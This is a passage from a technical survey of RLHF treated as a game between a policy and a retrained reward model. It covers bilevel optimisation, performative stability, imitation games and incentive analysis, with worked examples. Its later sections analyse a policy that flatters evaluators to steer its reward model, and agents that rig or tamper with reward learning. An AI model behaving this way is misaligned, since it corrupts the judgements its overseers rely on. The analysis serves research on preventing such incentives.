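The upper problem's data depends on the lower problem's solution. If φ changes, the optimal policy changes, and so do the trajectories that evaluators compare. Ordinary RLHF fits φ to its stored comparisons as though every φ would have produced the same ones. Chakraborty and colleagues regard this as an error in the objective. The full gradient has two terms:

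dG/dφ = E[ ∂log P/∂φ ] + E[ log P · d log ρ(θ*(φ))/dφ ]

The first term is the usual fit to the labels. In the second, ρ is the probability that the policy produces the pair, so this term measures how a change in the reward model shifts the policy towards pairs whose labels the reward model predicts well or badly. Computing it requires dθ*/dφ, which comes from implicit differentiation as in the previous section, but with the roles swapped, so the Hessian to invert is now that of the policy's objective. The method also requires a unique optimal policy for each φ, and in practice approximates that policy with a limited number of gradient steps.

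In the running example, the second term can reverse the direction of the update. The policy's response is y = 5w, and the leader minimises ½(wy − U(y))². At w = 0.2 the policy chooses y = 1, where the line predicts 0.2 and the evaluator reports 7.41. An ordinary refit raises w, but the full gradient lowers it because a higher w would move the policy to still better outputs, which the line would underrate by even more. With small steps along the full gradient, every starting weight below about 0.375 leads to w ≈ −0.27, where true utility is 0.36. Fitting that ignores the dependence reaches this poor solution only from negative weights.

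The full gradient is correct for its objective, but that objective is accurate prediction, which rules out the designers' best weight. PARL's general framework allows any measure of the policy's merit as the objective of the upper problem. If that measure were true utility, the leader would choose w = 0.4, but the version for RLHF uses the likelihood of the labels.

A perfect reward model would not remove this problem. If evaluators split evenly on a pair, even the correct probabilities give an average log loss of 0.69, compared with 0.20 for a pair on which 95% agree. The leader can therefore improve its objective by choosing a reward that leads the policy to produce pairs evaluators agree on. The policy-first steering term, by contrast, is zero when the reward model is accurate everywhere.

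Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm, A-PARL, on a simulated walking robot and on door-opening and button-pressing tasks. A simulated teacher compared trajectories using the true reward, with human-like mistakes and randomness added. The main baseline, PEBBLE, alternates between fitting the reward and training the policy without the extra term. A-PARL's average performance over five runs came close to that of a policy trained on the true reward, and the paper reports that A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task. After half a million steps, A-PARL's robot opened the door while PEBBLE's got stuck.

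These results support faster learning on a few control tasks, and 63% is the best case. The door comparison is a single example, and a robot that gets stuck has not necessarily exploited its reward. Inverting the policy's Hessian is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters, so later work looked for ways to avoid it.

### Replacing the policy's optimality with a penalty

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, object that implicit differentiation generally assumes a strongly convex lower problem, while a policy's total reward is not even convex in its parameters. They drop the requirement that the policy be exactly optimal and charge the leader for any shortfall. If f(φ, θ) is the leader's loss and V(φ, θ) the policy's total reward, regularisation included, the problem becomes

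minimise f(φ, θ) + λ · [ max over θ′ of V(φ, θ′) − V(φ, θ) ]

over φ and θ together. The bracket is the reward that the policy loses by failing to best-respond, and λ sets the price of that loss. If f always lies between −5 and 5, setting λ to 1,000 guarantees that at the global minimum the policy is within 0.01 of its best achievable reward.

The gradient of the bracket with respect to φ needs only first derivatives. It is the average of ∂r/∂φ over the optimal policy's behaviour minus the same average over the current policy's behaviour. Each step still requires a nearly optimal policy for the current reward. Shen and colleagues also propose a second penalty based on the Bellman error, which compares the policy's actions with the optimal long-run value of each action. This penalty can reach high accuracy with a smaller λ, but it needs a regularised policy objective.

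With a finite λ, the penalised solution can include a policy that is not optimal for the chosen reward, if that policy benefits the leader. In the example, the bracket equals 0.1(y − 5w)². Suppose the designer wants to maximise true utility but cannot set w above 0.2. With λ = 10, the penalised solution pairs w = 0.2 with y ≈ 1.75, which is much better than the y = 1 that a policy trained on this reward would choose. With λ = 1,000, it gives y ≈ 1.02. A developer should therefore retrain a policy on the chosen reward before trusting the predicted outcome.

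### SAIL: one set of parameters for both players

For language models, the KL penalty allows a shortcut. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

so every policy is the best response to a reward that one can read off from its own probabilities. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. If training has made the preferred response ten times as probable as under π₀ and left the other unchanged, then with β = 0.2 the gap between their rewards is 0.46, and the implied chance of preference is 61%.

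Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses this identity to train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) substitutes the same identity into the bilevel problem. This removes the lower problem and leaves a single maximisation over θ, with both responses in each pair drawn from the current policy. The gradient is the DPO gradient plus a term for the policy's effect on which pairs it produces, and neither term contains a Hessian.

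The added term favours pairs whose winner the policy's implicit reward already predicts with confidence. Ding and colleagues interpret this as encouraging the policy to generate diverse responses and explore. But a policy could also raise the objective by avoiding comparisons on which its implicit reward is wrong, much as PARL's leader could. The reduction also removes the separate, simpler reward model, so it cannot represent the failure in the running example, where the policy could move freely but the reward model had to remain a straight line.

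SAIL can reduce the need for an evaluator as well. Two of its three variants label some comparisons with the policy's own implied preferences, mixed with labels from the original dataset. The third uses a reward model trained beforehand. Ding and colleagues compared all three with DPO on Llama-3 8B, using a judge model to measure how often each system's answer beat the answer preferred in the dataset:

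| Training method | Source of new responses | Source of new labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | None | 39.1% |
| SAIL-DDP | None | The policy | 36.4% |
| SAIL-DPP | The policy | The policy | 50.4% |
| SAIL-DPR | The policy | A fixed reward model | 47.2% |

Both variants that generate new responses did better than DPO. However, they change both the data and the gradient, and the main comparison is with training on a fixed dataset, so most of the gain could come from the new responses. In tests on a smaller model, SAIL-DPP became unstable when self-generated data made up more than 30% of the mix or the added gradient's coefficient exceeded 0.4. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* that SAIL's objective is not guaranteed to be strongly concave, and they add another KL term to address this.

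### Offering a reward that differs from the utility

PARL's RLHF objective and SAIL both require the reward to predict preferences, but Wang and colleagues drop that requirement. In their model, the leader knows the user's utility U but can give the policy any reward r between 0 and a cap B. The policy best-responds with the closed form above, and the leader chooses r to maximise the average of U.

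They illustrate the benefit with a political question to which the base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and the KL penalty has weight β = 1. If the leader offers these true values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the base model. Offering 0 and 3 instead raises this to 69% and increases the user's average utility from 1.23 to 1.69. Truthful rewards are therefore not the best choice when the penalty pulls the policy towards a biased base model.

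For more than two answers, the best reward follows from one derivative. Raising the reward of a response y changes average utility at the rate

π(y|x)/β · ( U(x, y) − average U under π )

Raising a response's reward increases the leader's utility if the response is better than the policy's current average and decreases it if the response is worse. The leader should therefore give every better response the maximum reward, B, and every worse one the minimum, 0. The optimal reward switches from 0 to B at a threshold, which must equal the average utility of the resulting policy. Wang and colleagues prove that each prompt has exactly one such threshold, and they estimate it by repeated bisection, using responses sampled from the base model.

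The same calculation works for the running example if the policy can choose any distribution over y, the reference is a standard normal, β = 0.2 and rewards are limited to the range 0 to 1. Using true utility, scaled down to that range, as the reward yields an average utility of 7.96. The optimal reward is 1 for y between about 1.45 and 2.55 and 0 elsewhere, and it yields 9.14. This reward doesn't indicate which output in that band is best, but it moves more of the policy's probability into the band than scaled utility does.

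Without the cap, the reward could push the policy arbitrarily far from the base model. Wang and colleagues prove that their method keeps the KL divergence below TB/β for responses of at most T tokens. For 128 tokens, B = 10 and β = 1, that limit is 1,280, whereas the tenfold change in probability described earlier corresponds to 2.3. The bound shows how the cap and the reward strength trade off, but a developer would still have to find a safe setting by experiment.

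In practice, a hard threshold is fragile because a small error in an estimated score can switch a reward from 0 to B. Wang and colleagues instead tested a smooth S-shaped curve centred on the threshold. They applied it during text generation, without retraining the models, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B on two sets of prompts. Shaping the reward this way raised the average reward in all six comparisons with the unshaped method, by 0.10 to 0.32 points. GPT-4 judged the shaped answers better than or equal to the unshaped ones in about 67% of pairings.

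The same learned model supplies the reward in these results and stands in for the user's utility, so the gains mainly show that shaping optimises this proxy better. Tests scored by a second reward model are more informative. Shaping still helped in these tests, but the gain depended on which two models were used. It was 0.20 points (3.20 to 3.40) when the models were related and only 0.06 (−4.58 to −4.52) in another case, where the guiding and scoring models disagreed on 40% of pairs.

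### What the leader has to know

Both the threshold and the choice of w = 0.4 require the leader to know true utility. Developers usually have a model learned from preferences, and shaping can magnify its errors. Suppose that in the political example the learned utilities are the wrong way round, and the user in fact values the left-leaning answer at 2 and the neutral one at 1:

| Rewards offered (left-leaning, neutral) | Chance of neutral answer | Utility if the model is right | Utility if it is reversed |
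|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10% | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 1, 2 | 23% | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| 0, 3 | 69% | 1.69 | 1.31 |

Passing on the mistaken utilities leaves this user 0.13 worse off than the base model does, and shaping them leaves the user 0.59 worse off. Wang and colleagues report that their method's performance barely changes when they add random noise to the rewards, but independent noise tends to average out, unlike a reversed preference. They also assume a benign user, since a reward model that reflects malicious preferences would produce a malicious policy.

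To compute its gradient, PARL needs preferences over trajectories from the policy that the current reward produces, but not the utility function itself. In its experiments, a simulated teacher with access to the true reward provided these preferences. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) relaxes the assumption of accurate labels by optimizing SAIL's objective against the worst evaluator within a set distance of the nominal one. This protects against limited label errors if developers can estimate the errors' maximum size.

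### A follower without foresight

In all of these models the policy is myopic, so it cannot give up reward now to get a more favourable reward model later. If a policy's update did account for its influence on the reward model, the designers' forecast would fail. In the example, a reward model that leads can settle at w ≈ 0.79 on the forecast that the policy will choose y ≈ 3.96, but a foresighted policy would move to y ≈ 1.94. This deviation is welcome when the labels are honest, but if the policy could also persuade the evaluator, a similar move could lower true utility, and the designers' model would not predict it.

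Retraining also undermines the commitment, since a refit to honest labels would overwrite w = 0.4. The designer could instead commit to refitting the reward model to whatever the policy produces. But the best response to that rule accounts for the refit, which leads back to the policy-first solution at y ≈ 1.94.

Designers can reply that the models describe ordinary training correctly, because standard updates are myopic and developers decide how to compute them. Developers can therefore keep the policy myopic and correct for its behaviour themselves, without giving it a reason to influence its own reward model. This reply is convincing for a single round of training, where the update rule is known, but weaker over many rounds. Developers who keep whichever policies score best after retraining may favour policies that influence the reward model, even if no single update was designed to encourage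 this.

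## Neither side leads: simultaneous play and repeated retraining

A leader has to account for the other side's reply, but in ordinary training neither optimiser does. In the 50-coordinate simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the policy takes one gradient step each round, and then the reward model takes one. Each adjusts to the other, and training of this kind can settle only at a fixed point, where neither update changes anything.

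This view describes what developers actually run, and it requires neither choosing a leader nor computing an inverse Hessian. Its predictions depend on where the fixed points are and whether training reaches them. A theory of models that alter their own data addresses both questions.

### Stable and optimal are different

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Two definitions of a good model then come apart:

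Performatively stable: θ_S minimises the average loss over θ, with data from D(θ_S)

Performatively optimal: θ_O minimises the average loss over θ, with data from D(θ)

A stable model is the best one for the data it has caused, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss when every model is evaluated on the data it would itself cause.

Their smallest example is a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + (μ + εθ)X, while the model predicts ½ + θX. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, refitting repeatedly from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards the stable value, 0.25. When X = 1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches the true frequency. The optimal value is θ = 0.33. That model predicts 83% when the true frequency is 77%, but its squared error is lower (0.183 compared to 0.188)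 because its more extreme predictions make the coin more predictable. Training a reward model as the leader, as in PARL, also favours making its own data easier to predict.

In iterative RLHF, the deployed model is the policy, and the refitted reward model responds to it. The running example's Nash points at y ≈ 3.96 and y ≈ −1.33 are performatively stable, because retraining there changes neither the policy nor the reward model. Neither point is performatively optimal, because the policy's objective is highest at y ≈ 1.94, the solution when the policy leads. Perdomo and colleagues likewise find that in strategic classification, where people adjust their features after an institution deploys a classifier, the institution's Stackelberg equilibrium is exactly its performative optimum.

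### When repeated retraining converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants:

- The sensitivity, s, limits how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters move by one unit. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The curvature, c, is the least rate at which the slope of the loss increases with the parameters.
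- The smoothness, m, limits how much that slope changes when the parameters or a data point move by one unit.

Full retraining finds the exact best model for the latest data in every round. When it is run from two different starting models, each round multiplies the distance between them by at most s·m/c. If this factor is below 1, meaning s < c/m, the process is a *contraction* and converges to a single stable point from any start. When this condition fails, or when curvature is not positive, retraining never settles in some constructed examples.

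In the running example, the policy's loss is 0.1y² − wy, and the weight w plays the role of the data. The loss has curvature 0.2, and a one-unit change in w changes its slope by 1, so the condition requires the best-fitting weight to move by less than 0.2 per unit of y. Near y = 3.96 it moves by 1.13 per unit, so the condition fails there.

Full retraining of both sides maps y to U(y)/(0.2y). This map has a slope of about −5.7 at the stable point, so retraining moves the policy away from that point, and a small error changes sign and grows almost sixfold in each round. Starting from y = 3.90, the policy goes to 4.34, then 2.23, then 22.1. Utility is practically zero at 22.1, so the refitted line is almost flat and the policy falls to almost zero. The next refit makes the line so steep that y exceeds 10⁵⁰.

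Smaller steps change this. Suppose that the policy still responds exactly, with y = 5w, but the reward model takes a single gradient step of size 0.005 per round. Gauthier and colleagues prove convergence for small enough steps, and in the example a step below about 0.019 is small enough near the stable point. Starting from y = 1, the path is:

| Round | Output y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.41 |
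| 2 | 1.41 | 9.02 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 9.96 |
| 6 | 3.09 | 7.02 |
| 8 | 3.72 | 4.11 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 3.36 |

The policy moves past the best output and continues to the stable point. Each grade that developers collect for retraining is the true utility of the current output, so the grades show the decline in utility. A developer who tracked the average grade could stop near round 4. Comparisons between two outputs of the same policy would not reveal the decline, because they have no common scale across rounds.

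Small policy steps also work. If the reward model refits fully and the policy moves by η(w − 0.2y), then η = 5 reproduces full retraining, and any η below about 1.5 converges near y ≈ 3.96, even though the sensitivity is far above the theorem's limit. For gradient steps, Perdomo and colleagues require an even lower sensitivity, below about 0.17 in the example. Their conditions are sufficient for any response of a given size, whatever its direction. Here the refit counteracts the policy's move, and small steps keep that correction from overshooting.

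A stronger penalty also helps, because it adds curvature. In the example, full retraining converges near its stable point once β exceeds 2.5. With β = 3, it settles at y ≈ 1.82, where true utility is 9.90. A policy that led under the same penalty would choose y ≈ 1.26, where true utility is 8.48. Performative optimality is defined by the policy's own objective, which includes the penalty, so if the penalty is too strong, a stable policy can serve the designers better than an optimal one.

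### How far apart the two can be

Even if retraining converges, the result may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Ls/c of every optimal point, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. When the data barely respond to the model, s is close to zero, so stable and optimal points nearly coincide.

The bound is uninformative for the running example. If the output must lie between 1 and 4, then L = 4 and the largest sensitivity is 2.96. With c = 0.2, the bound allows the stable and optimal outputs to be 119 units apart, although the permitted range spans only 3. The actual distance is 2.02. The theorem can reassure a developer only if the reward model changes little when the policy does, and a rigid model far from the truth does not meet that condition.

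### When only the reward responds

Performative prediction covers single decisions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends it to sequences of actions. In this setting, deploying a policy can change both the rewards and the transition probabilities, which specify how likely each state is to follow an action. For example, a recommender system can change what its users like and who uses it.

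A retrained reward model is a simpler special case. When a language model writes a response, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition appends that token. Retraining the reward model changes the scores but not the transition. In conversations with people, the transition also includes users' replies, so it changes if users learn to reply differently to a changed policy.

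Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, in which only the rewards depend on the policy. If the policy takes action *a* with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*. Always taking *b* is stable and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. With ε = 0.2, taking *a* with probability 0.25 gives an expected reward of 0.525 per step, because it raises the reward for *b*. A myopic learner drops *a* altogether because the reward for *b* is never lower than the reward for *a*.

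To make retraining converge, they subtract λ/2 times the squared length of the policy's *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, from the objective. Their theorem requires λ to be large relative to the environment's sensitivity. For 100 states and a discount factor of 0.9 (each step's reward counts 10% less than the one before), λ must be more than 240 million times the reward sensitivity, even if transitions don't respond to the policy at all.

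If transitions are fixed, retraining converges whenever λ exceeds the reward sensitivity, a much weaker condition than the general theorem requires. The set of possible occupancy measures is the same in every round, and the retrained policy's measure is the point in this set closest to the list of rewards divided by λ. Because the set is convex, this point moves no farther than the scaled rewards do. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between two occupancy measures by at most (reward sensitivity)/λ. Most of the difficulty in the general theorem comes from transitions that change the set.

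A similar argument applies to the KL penalty. Suppose that, for one prompt, changing the policy's probabilities by a total of 1 changes no score by more than s. Full retraining then converges if s is below β. With β = 0.2, moving 5% of the probability from some responses to others is a total change of 0.1, so the condition requires each score to change by less than 0.02. This is demanding, because developers retrain the reward model to correct its scores.

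Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, study a setting closer to a real reward model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the weights depend on the policy. This resembles retraining only the last layer of a neural reward model. Retraining again converges if the penalty is strong enough, but the proof assumes that any two different policies differ in their average features. A language model can produce far more responses than a reward model has features, which means that many different policies have the same average features. Mandal and Radanović note that without this assumption, the process can converge to some other policy with the same average features as the stable one.

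### Stability without a limit on the reward's response

The guarantees so far fail if a small change in the policy can make the scores jump. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, and after each refit the one it produces more often scores 0 while the other scores 1 (in a tie, the first response scores 0). No policy is stable, because the best reply is always to switch entirely to the response that scores 1.

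*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that a random mixture of policies can still be stable on average. Before each episode, the learner draws a policy from the mixture, and the environment responds to that policy. The mixture is *globally stable* if no single alternative policy would earn more on average across the environments that its policies induce. In the example, the learner could choose at random between producing the first response 51% of the time and producing it 49% of the time. Each of these policies earns 0.49. Any fixed alternative earns 0.50 on average, so switching to one would gain only 0.01.

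Mandal builds such mixtures with Hedge, an algorithm that gives an action more probability the more value it has accumulated in earlier rounds. Over T rounds, the possible gain from an alternative shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, down to a floor that depends on how widely the transitions vary between policies. This holds however the reward responds. Retraining a reward model doesn't change the transitions, so the floor is zero and the mixture approaches global stability no matter how abruptly the scores change.

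When transitions do respond, he can guarantee only *local stability* without further assumptions. Local stability weights an alternative's advantage in each state by how often the current policy visits that state, whereas global stability weights it by how often the alternative would visit. The two are the same when a policy answers each prompt once, because every policy then receives the same prompts at the same frequencies.

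This removes the sensitivity condition, but a policy in the mixture can be far from optimal in its own environment. For example, the policy that produces the first response 51% of the time earns 0.49 and could earn 1 by switching. The theorem also assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn. Mandal explicitly excludes environments that respond to the mixture as a whole, which includes cases where developers train one reward model on the pooled outputs of several policies. A stable mixture, like a stable policy, is also not guaranteed to have high true utility.

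### Update speed and leadership

If one side adapts much faster than the other, it has already responded by the time the slower side moves again. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue that relative update speed decides who effectively leads. The classifier leads if it updates more slowly than people adapt to it, and follows if it updates faster. Which game describes iterative RLHF would then depend on the training schedule.

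Moving slowly produces the leader's solution only if the slower side also learns from results that include the faster side's response. In the running example, a policy that takes tiny gradient steps while the reward model refits completely still settles at y ≈ 3.96, because each step treats the current weight as fixed.

Suppose instead that the policy tries two outputs, 3.86 and 4.06, and waits for a refit after each. Its reward minus the penalty is 2.05 for the first and 1.15 for the second. The difference implies a slope of −4.50, which is the leader's full gradient at y ≈ 3.96, including the steering term. This method doesn't require a formula for the reward model's response, because the rewards are measured after each refit and already reflect that response. Following slopes measured this way leads to y ≈ 1.94.

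Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm. It estimates the gradient from pairs of slightly different policies, each evaluated in the environment it induces. It then uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which moves part of the way towards the permitted policy that lies furthest in the gradient's direction, so the probabilities remain valid. Previous work in performative reinforcement learning aimed only at stable policies, and this was the first method proven to reach an optimal one in polynomial time.

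The proof requires that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, and that the policy visits every state often enough. It also requires *regulariser dominance*, meaning that a bonus for randomness in the policy is strong relative to the environment's response. Under these conditions, every point where the measured gradient is zero is optimal. If the bonus is too weak, such a point may fall short of the optimum by an amount that grows with the environment's sensitivity.

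Applying this to a language model would take a lot of data and computation. Each comparison needs two policies, new judgements for both and two refits of the reward model, and a policy with billions of parameters can change in billions of directions. The principle is easier to use when developers choose among a few complete training runs by their scores after retraining, because that selection acts as a slow leader.

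### Training the reward against the policy

In all of these models, the reward model is trained to predict the evaluator, but simultaneous play has a different outcome if the reward model has a different goal. For example, *adversarial imitation* trains a policy to copy an expert's behaviour. The reward model learns to score the expert's behaviour as far above the policy's as possible, and the policy learns to raise its own score. Once the policy behaves exactly like the expert, any reward model would give them the same score.

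The running example shows how much the reward side's goal matters. Suppose the evaluator's grades are replaced with a single demonstration of the best output, y = 2, and the reward stays linear, with w between −1 and 1. The reward side then maximises w(2 − y), the gap between the expert's score and the policy's, while the policy still maximises wy − 0.1y². The only Nash equilibrium is y = 2 with w = 0.4, which is also the designer's solution when the designer leads. The linear reward that led a myopic policy to 3.96 is adequate here because its slope only has to give the direction from the policy's output to the expert's.

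Reaching this equilibrium is still a problem. If the sides take turns best-responding, w forever jumps between −1 and 1, and y between −5 and 5. But simultaneous gradient steps spiral inwards if they are small enough.

In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) place this method in a wider family. In their game, the reward model must satisfy a set of rankings between behaviours, and the policy maximises the resulting reward. The imitation methods GAIL and AIRL are the case where every ranking puts the expert above the current policy. Rankings can also come from people's preferences between two imperfect behaviours. Either the policy or the reward model can lead, and the two choices give algorithms with complementary strengths when the environment changes.

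The paper's own ranking loss trains the reward towards 0 on the worse behaviour and towards a chosen value k on the better one. At an equilibrium, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's has an upper bound that depends on two errors, one in fitting the rankings and one in optimising the policy. This bound tightens slowly as the ranking error falls. With rewards between 0 and 1, k = 1 and perfect policy optimisation, a ranking error of 0.0002 guarantees only that the gap is at most 80% of its largest possible size. Guaranteeing at most 10% would require a ranking error of about 0.00000005.

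Adversarial imitation removes one way the policy can influence its reward model. The policy's outputs are always labelled "worse than the expert" in the training data, so a persuasive output cannot get a higher grade from an evaluator. The label becomes false once the policy surpasses the expert, and training then pulls the policy back toward the expert. The method therefore suits tasks that an expert can demonstrate, whereas developers often use RLHF because people can recognise a good answer more easily than produce one.

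### Games with a fixed judge

Several methods with similar names describe games between other players. In *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), two policies compete to produce the response that a preference model favours. The preference model compares responses directly instead of scoring each one, so it can represent cyclic preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores would rate all three equally. In the Nash equilibrium, each policy produces each response a third of the time, and no other policy beats this mix more than half the time.

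In Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), the second policy sees the first policy's response before answering. This order matters because the second policy can improve on that particular response. In the circular example, it can always pick the response that beats the first, so it wins 70% of the time.

In Chu and colleagues' Stackelberg game preference optimization (SGPO), the policy plays against a worst-case distribution of preferences, not a model fitted to the policy's outputs.

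None of these three games includes a reward model that developers retrain on the policy's outputs. Each policy affects its opponent's best choice but leaves the judge unchanged, so there is no steering term from retraining. Finding an equilibrium in NLHF therefore doesn't establish whether the loop between a policy and its reward model will settle. If developers also retrain the preference model on the competing policies' responses, they reintroduce that loop and make the preference model an additional player.

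## Removing the learner's incentive to influence its reward

A policy gains nothing by trying to change a judge that never learns, but it can gain if the judge is retrained. One line of research tries to remove that possible gain while still retraining the judge. Its central concept is the *incentive*. A learner has an incentive to influence something if changing it would raise the quantity its training maximises. An incentive in this sense is a property of the training objective and doesn't imply that the learner intends anything.

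Ordinary RLHF omits the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues treat this omission as a defect, but research on incentives gives a reason to leave the term out. A gradient that includes it favours any change in the reward model that raises later scores, even if the change makes the scores less accurate. Without the term, training gives the policy no credit for raising its later scores by changing the reward model.

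Suppose the policy in the running example can add an amount of flattery, f, as well as choose y. Flattery raises the evaluator's recorded grade by 2f, lowers true utility by f and incurs a penalty of 0.1f² for the policy. The reward model still sees only y. A myopic policy adds no flattery, because with w fixed, flattery brings a penalty and no reward. It ends at y ≈ 3.96, as before, with a true utility of 3.14. A leading policy anticipates that the refit will turn the higher grade into higher reward, so it chooses y ≈ 1.94 and f = 10. The flattery lowers its true utility from 9.99 to about zero. Foresight gave higher true utility when the policy could not corrupt the labels, so the argument for myopia depends on how far the policy can corrupt them.

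### Rigging a reward-learning process

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. A *history* is the complete record of the agent's actions and observations, and a reward function assigns each history a number. The paper defines a learning process as a map from each history h to a probability distribution P(R | h) over reward functions R. Refitting a reward model is a special case in which each history leads to one fitted function with certainty.

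The agent maximises its expected reward under whichever function it ends up with:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R(h)

The first sum runs over histories h and the second over reward functions R. The policy π determines which histories are likely, so it affects both what the agent achieves and which function scores the achievement. Two conditions limit the second effect:

- A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise it is *riggable*.
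- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts.

In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker function yields a reward of 10, and the doctor function yields 1.

| What the parents would answer | Learning process |
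|---|---|
| The same career, either one with equal chance | Uninfluenceable |
| Either career with equal chance, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Riggable |

In the first case, either parent reveals the same fact. In the second, the chance that the answer is "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines its career. In the third, the child picks its own reward function.

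Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 under both functions:

| Action | Banker function | Doctor function | Function adopted | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever reward function is correct, but the agent asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of reward in this way. Any riggable process can produce this failure after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

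A riggable process can also give the agent an incentive to avoid learning. In the gridworld version, the agent can collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Both parents would answer "doctor", but an agent that hasn't asked gives each reward function a weight of one half. The trained agent takes the money without asking either parent, for a nominal reward of 4.9. Under the doctor function it gets −0.1, when it could have had 0.9 by taking the stethoscope.

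Iterative RLHF can be riggable even when labelers answer honestly. In the running example, the policy's choice of output shifts the fitted slope in a predictable direction.

An unriggable learning process can still lead to bad behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess agent that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. Reversing leaves the average reward function unchanged, at half "white wins" and half "black wins", but the agent does it because losing on purpose is easier. They also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, over a larger set of possible environments, with the same optimal behaviour. So even an uninfluenceable process can reward the chess agent for losing. These conditions limit the agent's control over what it learns, but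 whether the learned reward is the right one depends on how the designers tied it to the environment.

Removing the incentive also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. Developers retrain on new judgements to avoid having to do that.

### Fixed preferences and changing beliefs

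*Assistance games* are a way to build an uninfluenceable process. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a preference parameter fixed at the start. The human knows the parameter, and the robot has only a prior over it. The robot can change the world, the human's behaviour and its own beliefs, but not the parameter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the robot's current belief.

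The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach. In one published example, a person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. A robot that expects people to act this way, and starts with a uniform prior, would infer a clear preference and make 90 paperclips, for a total value of 47.8. If both understand that making one of each signals near-indifference, the person does so, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. RLHF has no such exchange, because the evaluator's role is to report a judgement, not to choose the most instructive one.

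In this game the robot cannot expect to push its own average belief in a chosen direction. For an action a, a possible observation o and a candidate reward R,

Σ P(o | a) · P(R | o, a) = Σ P(R, o | a) = P(R)

where the sums run over observations. The last step holds because the action has no effect on which preferences the person has. Averaged over what the robot might observe, its belief after the action therefore equals its belief before.

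Take a robot that is 60% confident that a user prefers short answers, and compare a neutral question with a leading one:

| Question | "Yes" if the user prefers short answers | "Yes" if not | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Leading | 95% | 90% | 61% | 43% | 60% |

The leading question gets more agreement, but the agreement is weaker evidence, and the two effects cancel exactly.

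The possible increases and decreases in the robot's belief cancel out on average only if it interprets the answers correctly. Suppose that its planner accounts for the question being leading, but its belief update treats every answer as a reply to the neutral question. The planner then assigns "yes" a probability of 93%, and asking raises the expected belief from 60% to 76.5%. A policy that plans ahead can exploit a reward model in the same way if the model takes labels at face value. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains why data alone can't prevent this. The agent never observes the intended reward, so the designers must specify how people's judgements relate to it. The usual assumption, that people choose better options more often, doesn't describe judgements the agent has tampered with.

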